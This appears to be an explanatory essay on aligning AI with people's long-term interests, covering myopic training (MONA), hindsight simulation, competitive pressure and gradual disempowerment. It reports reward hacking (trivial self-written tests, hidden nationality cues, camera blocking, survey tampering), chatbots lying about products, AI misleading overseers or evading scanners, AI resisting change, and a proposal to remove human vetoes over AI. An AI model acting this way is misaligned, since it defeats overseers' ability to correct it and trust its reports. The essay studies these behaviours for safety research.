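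Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The document also doesn't specify a process of reflection, so Claude has to estimate what a person would endorse. Since Anthropic trains Claude on the document, the company's view of a good life will influence those estimates. A critique published by Lawfare describes the document's values as distinctly Western and centred on the autonomous individual. Anthropic also calls Claude central to its commercial success, so the company has its own reason to want users to come back.

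### The paternalism objection

An AI that acts on what people would want after reflection, instead of what they ask for, may be *paternalistic*, meaning that it overrides their choices for their own good. A customer who wants one more video at midnight may know how tired they will be tomorrow and think it worthwhile. The AI could only guess what the customer would want after reflection, and a wrong guess would impose someone else's judgment on an adult who had already decided.

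One reply is that the feed isn't neutral. Autoplay already favours the customer's impulsive side, and a company that removes it overrides nobody. The company is also meant to apply the customer's own standard. A guest who asks the host to put the chips away loses no freedom when the host does. Anthropic relies on a similar distinction when it asks Claude to care about users' wellbeing without imposing its own notion of what is good for them.

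The app could ask customers in the morning how long they want to watch that evening, stop the feed at that point, and let them switch the limit off. This takes their considered preference into account and leaves the final decision to them. The limit won't help customers who switch it off every night. Either they never really wanted it or they keep giving in to impulse, and the app can't easily distinguish the two cases.

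The charge of paternalism is much weaker against an AI that questions the launch itself. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and here the board's decision would leave its customers worse off. The board could complain that the AI had taken the decision away from it, but not that the AI had done so for the board's own good. Anthropic, too, limits the user's right to decide to matters "within their own life and purview".

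### Letting AI systems do the reflecting

Bentham's Bulldog would solve the uptake problem by taking the final decision away from people. Most high-stakes decisions should eventually pass to AI systems that study moral arguments and revise their own values in response, according to this proposal. The handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, reason well about philosophy, hold stable preferences, and have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a human veto after that would do more harm than good, like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

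The chess comparison works because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but the 10 percent board and its critics disagree about how much year ten should count. Suppose an AI in charge of the launch decided that year ten deserves a weight of 0.9 and held the feature back. The customers would keep their evenings, but the board would not have changed its mind and would launch the feature as soon as it regained control. Amplification and debate were supposed to find out what the principal would conclude, but here the AI would have substituted its own conclusion.

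Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand over power in this way. Voters elect representatives, and every generation leaves the future to successors whose values will differ from its own. But voters can remove their representatives, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process. If the board can take control back, it can do so at the first decision it dislikes, which brings back the uptake problem. Without that power, the board has no remedy if the AI is wrong.

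The proposal also leaves partly open whose reflection counts. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI systems to follow objective moral truths if there are any. If there aren't, they should follow a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection, weighted by how many would reach each one. Someone would still have to choose which people and what process to use in working out those weights.

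Giving AI systems long-term goals of their own also raises a safety worry. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer models that simply obey the day's instructions, because a model with larger aims could more easily conclude that it must undermine human control for the greater good. An obedient model would avoid that danger, but it would also build an autoplay feed if told to. Anthropic takes a middle position. It wants Claude to have good values and to refuse seriously unethical requests, but for now it ranks not undermining legitimate human oversight above those values, even when Claude is confident that it is right.

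## Training AI on immediate approval while judging long-term effects

Some safety researchers hope to avoid the danger of AI systems with long-term aims by training *myopic* systems, which optimise only their present step. This differs from the short-termism of a principal who cares little about later outcomes, because a myopic AI ignores only its own later rewards. It would hold the feature back if the overseer rewarded it for doing so, and an AI that plans ten years ahead could serve a board that wants only revenue this quarter.

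In this section, as before, the board is both principal and overseer. Launching still counts as short-termist by the outside standard, because the 150 outweighs the 100 by that standard.

### Why make an AI short-sighted

Suppose the company measures trust with a yearly customer survey and trains its AI on the results. An AI that learns to maximise its total score over ten years might rewrite the survey in year one so that it never shows a loss of trust. This would not raise its score that year, but it would raise later scores. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *Myopic training* rewards an AI only for its present step, so it gives the AI no reason to make a change that only raises later scores.

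Abram Demski's 2019 post *Partial Agency* compares myopia to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. A player's strategy affects the result directly, through the player's moves, and indirectly, because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. In equilibrium, each player optimises the direct effect and ignores the indirect one. A myopic AI similarly ignores its effect on its later rewards. Demski called his intuitions "very rough", and researchers had not yet agreed on a name or a definition for the idea.

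Amplification and debate fit well with myopia because the reward can stop at the end of a single question. A debater may plan several statements ahead, but its reward need not depend on anything after the verdict. The answer can still take long-term effects into account. If an AI reproduces what an HCH tree would say about the launch, the people in the tree do the planning, and the AI's answer will miss whatever they overlooked.

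Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic AI, since a system can acquire longer-term aims that its training never rewarded. Developers would therefore want to check what the training had produced. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes five designs that build on amplification and one that builds on debate, each with a second technique added. The debate design, for example, adds transparency tools, which help people inspect what a model has learned and might reveal aims that extend beyond the present step.

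### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise the expected sum of its rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's rule for choosing actions, $r_t$ is its reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 makes the training myopic. By itself, this would lead the AI to get the launch decision badly wrong, because it would count the immediate 100 and ignore the later 150.

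Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to add the overseer's forecast to the present reward. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In each state $s$, the AI learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training therefore teaches the AI to look ahead only as far as the overseer does.

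The table shows the launch's value under both objectives. The figure for ordinary training assumes that the company waits ten years, measures the lost trust accurately and sets $\gamma$ to match the board's discount rate. Holding back is worth 0.

| Board | Approval for launching | Total under MONA | Total under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, foresees the loss | −111.6 | −11.6: hold | −11.6: hold |
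| 3 percent, does not foresee it | 0 | 100: launch | −11.6: hold |
| 10 percent, foresees the loss | −57.8 | 42.2: launch | 42.2: launch |

Ordinary training does better for the second board, because the AI can learn from a loss that nobody predicted. But it also gives the AI a reason to rewrite the survey. Hiding the loss raises the patient board's total from −11.6 to 100, so a penalty of 1 for tampering would do little to deter it. Under MONA, the same penalty would be enough, because the AI gets no other reward for the tampering step.

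Neither method changes the result for the 10 percent board, whose own weight for year ten goes into both totals.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against *multi-step* reward hacking, in which no single step is enough on its own. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps also reinforced earlier ones.

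In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set that neither model had seen. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, which may have affected how they learned.

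In the second test, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while finances matched it 70 percent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model given ordinary training scored higher. Its summaries never mentioned nationality, but they described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the identical finances of a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as the finances allowed, and changing the nationality on an application made almost no difference to its score.

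The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a 4×4 grid. The AI was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. But the AI could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then scoring with both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath gives rates from data that the original team released. After ordinary training, the AI cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Because Heath used the original team's data, these figures confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an AI that always cheated, and training with MONA made it stop, so MONA does more than keep an AI from discovering the trick.

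The evidence is encouraging, but two of the experiments had only two steps and the third was a toy problem. It is also not entirely clear why the first one worked. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told Filan (2025) on the AXRP podcast that the early steps of a hack usually look odd to an overseer, who then rewards them less. Filan objected that a trivial test is still correct, so a grader who checks only correctness would have no reason to mark it down. Lindner replied that the grader, a language model, probably also favoured more thorough tests, as a person would. The team did not try a grader that checked only correctness. MONA may therefore need an overseer who rates the first step of a bad plan at least slightly below the alternatives, even without recognising the plan.

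### Where the foresight comes from

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens after the AI acts. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The AI being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Nationality affected the decisions again.

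Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. The table applies their ranking to the launch and combines two kinds of simulation in one row.

| Source of approval | How it would work for the launch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The board's own plan | The board asks whether the step would help it finish the job itself | Excludes plans that the board could not carry out |
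| The board's forecast | The board estimates how useful the step will be if the AI continues | The board may miss the 150 |
| A stronger forecaster | A research team or prediction market estimates the effects | The forecaster may not share the board's aims |
| A simulation | The board or the AI plays the plan out | The AI can learn to exploit the simulation |
| The real outcome | The board waits ten years | The incentives of ordinary training return |

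Amplification and debate belong in the third row. Before the board gives its approval, an HCH tree could research the loss of trust, or a debater could argue that trust will be lost. The research could take weeks, because the AI needs the approval only in training, not when it acts. But a better forecast helps only if the board asks the right question. If the board asks what next year's survey will show, an accurate forecaster will predict that a plan to rewrite the survey will produce good results. The board would then approve the plan without knowing why it scored so well.

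The AI can also influence the forecast. Filan raised an objection from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. A reader approves the first paragraph after imagining how the book will continue, but may imagine this wrongly or fail to notice that the book is turning into propaganda for AI. An AI could likewise describe the launch so attractively that the board no longer expects any loss of trust. The approval would rise from −111.6 to 0, and the patient board would get a launch that it would have rejected if it had known the facts.

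Myopic training does not remove this incentive, because the deception takes place within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and would combine MONA with other methods of oversight. Debate is an obvious candidate, because an opponent has a reason to point out what the attractive description omits. MONA would limit what the AI gains from preparing for the future, and debate would help the board judge the current step, but both would still use the weight that the board itself gives to year ten.

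### Judging after seeing the consequences

If overseers forecast badly, developers could show them simulated consequences before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A rating given as soon as a conversation ends depends on what the person expects to happen next, and the AI can make those expectations too optimistic. Instead, a separate model simulates what the person would do and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

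Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot can see the product details. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores about 0.77. A larger language model played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator.

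After training on immediate ratings, one small chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' actual score fell to −0.71. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the actual score was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, talked to one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.

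| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64 percent | 23 percent |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People liked both chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. But the study took each person about five minutes, and the consequence was a message on a screen, so it doesn't show that a simulation can predict how customers will feel in ten years.

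### When the simulation is wrong

A simulation does not need to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training with the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, the actual score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. They argue that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by encouraging them.

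But if the errors are always in the same direction, they could still make the launch decision wrong. Suppose the loss of trust is certain but appears in only half of the simulations. The 3 percent board would then see an average loss worth about 56 today and approve the launch. It would reject the launch only if the loss appeared in about nine out of ten simulations. A simulator is probably most likely to miss slow harms that have rarely happened before.

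Hindsight can also miss harms that the simulation leaves out. In one case, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them as well. The simulated outcome covered only the product the customer had bought, so it didn't show that the cheaper one would have worked. Similarly, a board that saw only its own revenue in year ten could miss the harm to customers.

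Someone must also decide how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is now the person's own yearly discount factor, and $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a year. To bring this bound down to 5 percent of the largest possible difference, a simulation for the 10 percent board must cover about 30 years. For the 3 percent board, it must cover about a century. These are worst-case figures, but they show that patient principals need longer simulations, which are also harder to get right.

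### Showing the loss to someone who expects it

Hindsight simulation helps when people fail to foresee a consequence. If the board that discounts at 3 percent had never heard of the lost trust, it would see the loss in the simulation and withhold its approval, and the AI would learn not to recommend the launch. The board that discounts at 10 percent already expects the loss of 150, so it learns nothing from a simulation that shows it and still values the launch at 42.2. Liang and colleagues define a person's utility with that person's own discount factor, so by their definition, an AI that recommends the launch to this board is well aligned.

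A vivid simulation might make the board more patient, as picturing future events does in experiments, but Liang and colleagues did not test for this. The result could also depend on the point in time from which the board is asked to judge, since it would probably condemn the launch when looking back from year ten. An AI trained on that later verdict would hold back, but only because the developer chose to ask the later board instead of the present one. The television purchases cannot show this difference, because the buyers learned the result almost immediately.

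Farquhar and colleagues have a different objection. They expect feedback based on outcomes to bring back multi-step reward hacking, and they cite their variant of the loan test as an example. Liang and colleagues rely on keeping the simulator independent of what the chatbot tells the customer. But the chatbot still influences what the simulated customer does, as any useful advice must. This influence is harmless when the chatbot cannot change the outcome being measured, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, but more dangerous when the AI can affect the measure itself, as it could with the trust survey.

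### What short sight costs

MONA gets its safety by limiting the AI to plans whose merits the overseer can see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move, so an AI trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Similarly, some redesign of the company's feature might earn the 100 without losing any trust, for reasons no board member can follow. An AI trained on real outcomes might find that design, but it might also find a way to fake the survey, and the board could not easily tell which it had found.

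MONA need not limit the AI to human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approvals accurately estimate how much reward would follow if an expert took over after each action, and training works perfectly, the AI earns at least as much reward as the expert. With perfect approvals, it would do as well as the best possible AI. In practice, they expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, when people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

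They also warned against relying on detection alone. Suppose a company trains an AI to make a profit, and the AI begins sending out ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the company then uses the scanner's results in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even from an overseer who had never thought of that trick.

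Developers could compromise by letting the AI optimise over the next few steps and using the overseer's forecast for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, moderate horizons still produced the intended behaviour, while longer ones led to more cheating. When the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, the AI needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The more steps cheating takes, the longer the horizon can safely be, but nobody knows in advance how many steps cheating would take in a real task. A slightly longer horizon can also make results worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an AI that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

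Heath tested what happens when an AI system has to learn the overseer's approval from examples. In small trials, the best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath thinks the AI mostly failed to learn the task. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether learned approval would prevent a capable AI from cheating.

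Neither Heath nor Farquhar and colleagues measured how much MONA reduces the performance of a commercial AI on long, realistic tasks. If the reduction is large, a company that adopts MONA on its own could lose customers to rivals that train on outcomes.

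## Short-term choices forced by competitors

Competition can affect the decision to launch as well as the choice of training method. So far the board has launched because it missed the loss of 150, gave in on the day, or cared little about year ten. A board with none of these faults may still launch if a rival is about to.

As before, launching is short-termist by the outside standard on which the 150 outweighs the 100. This time, though, the company may agree with that standard and launch anyway.

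### Two patient companies

Suppose two companies discount at 3 percent a year, foresee the loss of trust and keep to their plans. Each can launch a similar feature. A launch is worth −11.6 by itself, but if only one company launches, it also takes customers worth 60 from the other. The companies decide once, at the same time, and can't make a deal. Repeated dealings or an enforceable agreement could change the result. The table shows what one company gets.

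| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −60 |
| **Launch** | 48.4 | −11.6 |

If the rival holds back, the company earns 48.4 by launching and 0 by holding back. If the rival launches, the company loses 11.6 by launching and 60 by holding back. The company is 48.4 better off launching in either case, and so is its rival. Both therefore launch, and each ends up 11.6 worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither company is mistaken about the facts or about what it wants.

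The result depends on how many customers would switch companies. Launching is the better reply only if a lone launcher would win customers worth more than 11.6. If those customers were worth only 8, each company would do best to hold back, whatever the other did.

Another assumption in the table is that a company loses as much trust when both launch as when it launches alone. It might lose less, because angry customers would have nowhere better to go. If the loss in year ten were 130 instead of 150, a joint launch would be worth about 3 to each company, and neither would regret it. The customers would be no better off, and the companies would have escaped their dilemma by leaving more of the harm with them, though they have no choice in the game.

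### When the companies would launch anyway

Two companies that discount at 10 percent would also both launch, but each would value the joint launch at 42.2. Each would lose that value under an agreement to hold back, so neither would have a reason to want one. They would launch even without a rival, so they choose the short-termism that competition forces on the patient companies.

A patient company may also face an impatient one that launches whatever its rival does. The patient company then gets −60 if it holds and −11.6 if it launches, so it launches too. Paying its rival to hold back wouldn't be worthwhile either, because a joint hold is worth only 11.6 more to the patient company than a joint launch, and the rival would want at least 42.2 to agree. One impatient company can therefore set the time horizon of a whole market, even if everyone else in it has reflected carefully.

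### What more thought changes

Now suppose each company consults an HCH tree or a debate before it decides. The next table shows how the launch looks to a company before and after different kinds of reflection, with the 10 percent company for comparison. In every row, a company that holds back alone loses 60, and if both hold back, each gets 0.

| Company | Both launch | Launches alone | Best individual move | Prefers that both hold back |
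|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, has not foreseen the loss | 100 | 160 | Launch | No |
| 3 percent, foresees the loss | −11.6 | 48.4 | Launch | Yes |
| Foresees the loss and no longer discounts | −50 | 10 | Launch | Yes |
| Steady 10 percent | 42.2 | 102.2 | Launch | No |

Once the company learns about the 150, it regrets a launch that it would otherwise have celebrated. If it stops discounting altogether, its regret rises from 11.6 to 50. It may now also want an agreement that binds its rival. But launching remains its best individual move in every case, because it would lose 60 by holding back alone, which is more than even the undiscounted cost of launching. An overseer who reflected perfectly on the question "Should we launch?" would still answer yes, and an AI trained on that answer would learn to recommend launches.

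Reflection could change the move in two ways. First, it might reveal that the pressure is imaginary. The 60 is a forecast, and companies may overestimate it because a manager who wants to launch can cite the rival as a reason. An opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to check whether customers really switch. If the true figure were below 11.6, the patient company would hold back.

The other way is for the company to start caring about harm it does not pay for. Suppose customers suffer a further 100 that never costs the company anything. If the company doesn't discount, it would hold back once it gave that harm more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own losses, because it would then count the losses from launching as more than 60. But the side arguing for launch can again reply that customers who leave for the rival will suffer the same harm there. If so, holding back spares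 only the customers who stay, and the company would have to give the harm more weight before it held back.

### Telling pressure from preference

All four companies in the table would probably say that their rivals forced them to launch, because that sounds better than saying they don't care about year ten. Telling the companies apart requires seeing how they act under less competitive pressure.

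Some markets provide one naturally. Where customers are tied to long contracts or find switching difficult, a company that launches alone gains little. A patient company should hold back there, while a 10 percent company should still launch. The comparison isn't perfect, because customers who can't leave also can't punish a company for losing their trust, so the 150 may be smaller in these markets too.

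Another test is to offer both companies a rule that would bind them equally. The patient company should be willing to give up as much as 11.6 to get the rule, and the impatient one as much as 42.2 to stop it. Their lobbying is therefore better evidence than their statements about competition. However, a patient company might oppose the rule because it expects its rival to cheat. If it would have to hold back even when the rival cheated, it would need to be about 81 percent sure of the rival's compliance to prefer the rule to a joint launch. Opposition is much stronger evidence of impatience when the company trusts the enforcement.

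### Pressure from investors

Competition for investors can have the same effect as competition for customers, because investors must judge a business largely by the earnings it reports.

Suppose a company has underlying earnings of 500 this year, and a launch would add 100 by using up some of its customers' trust. Investors see only the total. They know most companies make such launches, so they subtract 100 from whatever a company reports. If the company launches, it reports 600 and investors correctly value it as a business that earns 500. If it doesn't, it reports 500 and investors value it as one that earns 400. A manager whose job depends on the share price will therefore launch, even though investors aren't misled.

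Economists call this *signal jamming*. The trap depends on investors being unable to see which companies have held back. A company that could prove it had held back would report 500 and get credit for 500. Better thinking by the board doesn't provide that proof, because the investors who need it are outside the company.

### How a forced choice could become permanent

A bad equilibrium between two companies may not last, because they could regret the launch, wait for a better moment and reverse it. Clarke asks why society could not do the same if AI systems were pursuing the wrong proxies, and describes five mechanisms that might prevent such a reversal.

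| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | An organisation that gives up AI by itself falls behind | Power companies that burn fossil fuels because cleaner ones would lose business |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the AI oppose limits on it | Facebook's $17 million of lobbying in the United States in 2019 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so critics can point only to a vague sense that something is wrong | The argument over whether capitalism is good in the long run |
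| Dependency and deskilling | People can no longer do without the AI or do its work themselves | Farming communities that had grown too large to return to hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The AI systems deceive people or resist being changed | British settlers' resistance to Māori control of New Zealand |

The first three mechanisms delay a remedy, and the last two could make the delay permanent. New Zealand's history shows how one mechanism can lead to another. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. But land sales strengthened the settlers, who later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. A chief who foresaw all this might still have bought guns, because his neighbours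 were buying them.

Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive. They were chosen because the mechanisms operated in them, and Clarke suggests also looking for cases where the mechanisms failed to appear.

Rohin Shah agreed with most of the post, but he thought the first three mechanisms were less important than dependency and opposition, which he saw as the main reasons to expect permanent drift. He seems right about permanence. If two companies find a way to stop using the feature together, they can do so unless they have already dismissed everyone who knew how to run their businesses without it.

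Shah also doubted one of Clarke's examples, in which American police departments keep using biased prediction software because it is cheap and helps them meet crime targets. He asked whether people with dictatorial power, who could consider the long-term effects, would choose more crime and higher costs to have only human bias. This again tests whether competitors impose the short-termism, because a dictator has no rivals. If a dictator would also keep the software, competition doesn't explain its use. Clarke accepted the point but added that the dictator should also consider the risk of entrenching such software, which could do more harm once AI is more capable.

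Clarke was writing about AI that does not reliably do what people want. If amplification and debate solved that problem, AI systems would have much less reason to resist their owners, and debaters could reduce the ambiguity by pointing out what the official measures miss. The incentive not to fall behind, the lobbying and the loss of skills would remain.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that analysts should pay less attention to who takes each step toward a disaster and more to the pressure that makes somebody take it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares a process driven by such pressure to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if its leader changes, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. Stopping one person from going can be harder than persuading everyone to go somewhere else.

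His main story begins with software that automates management. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than any human can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so regulators find it hard to show any harm. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need to live.

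Critch then retells the story with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. In one version, countries with loose rules grow rich, and stricter countries must relax theirs or lose importance. He concludes that giving each AI the right preferences is valuable, but people must also reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

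Similarly, both companies in the two-company game would still launch if one patient board were replaced with another. But the game supports only part of Critch's story, because its boards knowingly lose 11.6, whereas the shareholders in the production web lose everything, including their lives. Critch needs to explain why people would keep going when the losses became that large.

### Would a warning be enough?

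Christiano pressed this objection in the comments. He argued that competition may force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. An AI chief executive trying to help its shareholders would keep the company competitive and then let them decide how to use its wealth. If the company were heading for disaster, the AI would tell the board. In his view, therefore, a story in which shareholders end up with nothing is about AI that does not do what its users want.

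Critch replied that the board might have given up those conversations. In this scenario, the AI checks in regularly at first. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners satisfied while moving further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment.

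Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so an AI can be aligned enough for its board to keep using it and still lose some alignment with every concession. Christiano is willing to speak of degrees, but he puts this AI well below what he would call aligned. The more important disagreement is over how much a company must sacrifice to stay under human control.

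Christiano thinks the cost is tiny, and that people could spend generously on their own needs and still keep most of their influence. He estimates that if someone saved 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average was 99 percent, their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about 31 percent, which strengthens his point. Critch expects the costs of coordination to be high, and worries about small advantages that add up without ever being large enough to alarm a regulator. In the two-company game, they disagree about whether the 60 is right or should be closer to 8, and neither had measured it.

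Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in. A few powers with a large share of the world economy, such as the United States and China, could force companies to slow down. If AI advisers honestly told these powers' leaders that they were about to die, he expected the leaders to act to prevent it, as they have acted to avoid nuclear war. Critch still put the chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10 percent or more, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

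Shulman's argument is much stronger for extinction than for the launch, because leaders have an obvious personal reason to prevent their own deaths. A loss of 11.6 per company, ten years away, is more like climate change, which Shulman contrasts with nuclear war. Honest advisers could tell both boards exactly how much each company will lose from the joint launch, but in the game both boards already know this, so the warning helps only if it leads them to a deal.

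Competition also puts pressure on companies' choice of AI. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, points out in a comment on Clarke's post that anyone seeking economic, political or military gain has a lot to win from AI that plans far ahead. Companies could therefore give up myopic training and use AI with a long horizon to win a contest that none of them would choose to be in.

### When people are no longer needed

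Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Governments have historically needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even unsympathetic rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights.

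If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, the second reason weakens, which also weakens the first. Workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to spread from one system to another. For example, voters might ask the government to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to change the law and public opinion. People might stay rich while their influence declined, or eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

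Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem that can arise even if every AI obeys, and they write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that hand over more control. Amplification and debate are subject to this pressure because they take time. If one company spends a week debating every launch and its rival decides in a minute, the first may give up debate before it can affect any of its decisions.

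The argument is mainly a series of plausible incentives, and later work has tested different parts of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, not with AI working alone. These teams could displace people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. The shift could then start while a person is still nominally in charge of every task.

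*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made by Kulveit and colleagues and in similar accounts, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. If unemployment or political conflict interrupted that progress, the pressure to automate might ease while people still had some power. The pressure might also increase if struggling companies replaced staff faster to survive.

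*Position* (2026) accepts the argument and proposes a remedy, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares this danger to the situation in states that live on oil and don't depend on their people's work. The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests, because most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, as it claims. Rulers who don't need their people's labour may still have reasons to share the money, though citizens who depend on them to do so have lost some of their power.

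In online discussion of the problem, some people hope that a wise and honest AI would tell its users how to avoid disempowerment. A sceptic imagines the assistant confirming that only a massive reform of government would work, then refusing to help because the necessary steps are illegal and other AI systems are watching it. The user would understand the situation better but would be no more able to change it.

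*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People can rely heavily on AI without losing meaningful influence, and even a loss of influence is permanent only if they lose every realistic way to regain it. By this standard, two patient companies that regret their launch have lost customers' trust but are not yet trapped, because they can still withdraw the feature if each can rely on the other to do the same.

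## Protecting deliberation from competition and agreeing to slow down

Two patient companies that keep making launches they regret might do better if AI systems competed for them while their boards took time to decide what they wanted. They might also do better if they both agreed to hold back. Launching still counts as short-termist by the outside standard on which the 150 outweighs the 100.

### Letting AI systems compete

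Christiano sees AI that does what its users intend as a step toward the larger aim of keeping people's deliberation separate from their competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He argues that competition pushes people to adopt whatever views spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first.

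Two people, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. That is a lot to ask, because they would have to halt even economic development that might give one of them an edge later. Christiano proposes instead that each have an AI that earns money, defends them and keeps pace with the other's AI while Alice and Bob deliberate. Once they have decided, they tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have gained. People can already compete first and deliberate later, but years of competing change them. With capable enough AI, Alice's own efforts would add so little that she would lose almost nothing by spending her time deliberating.

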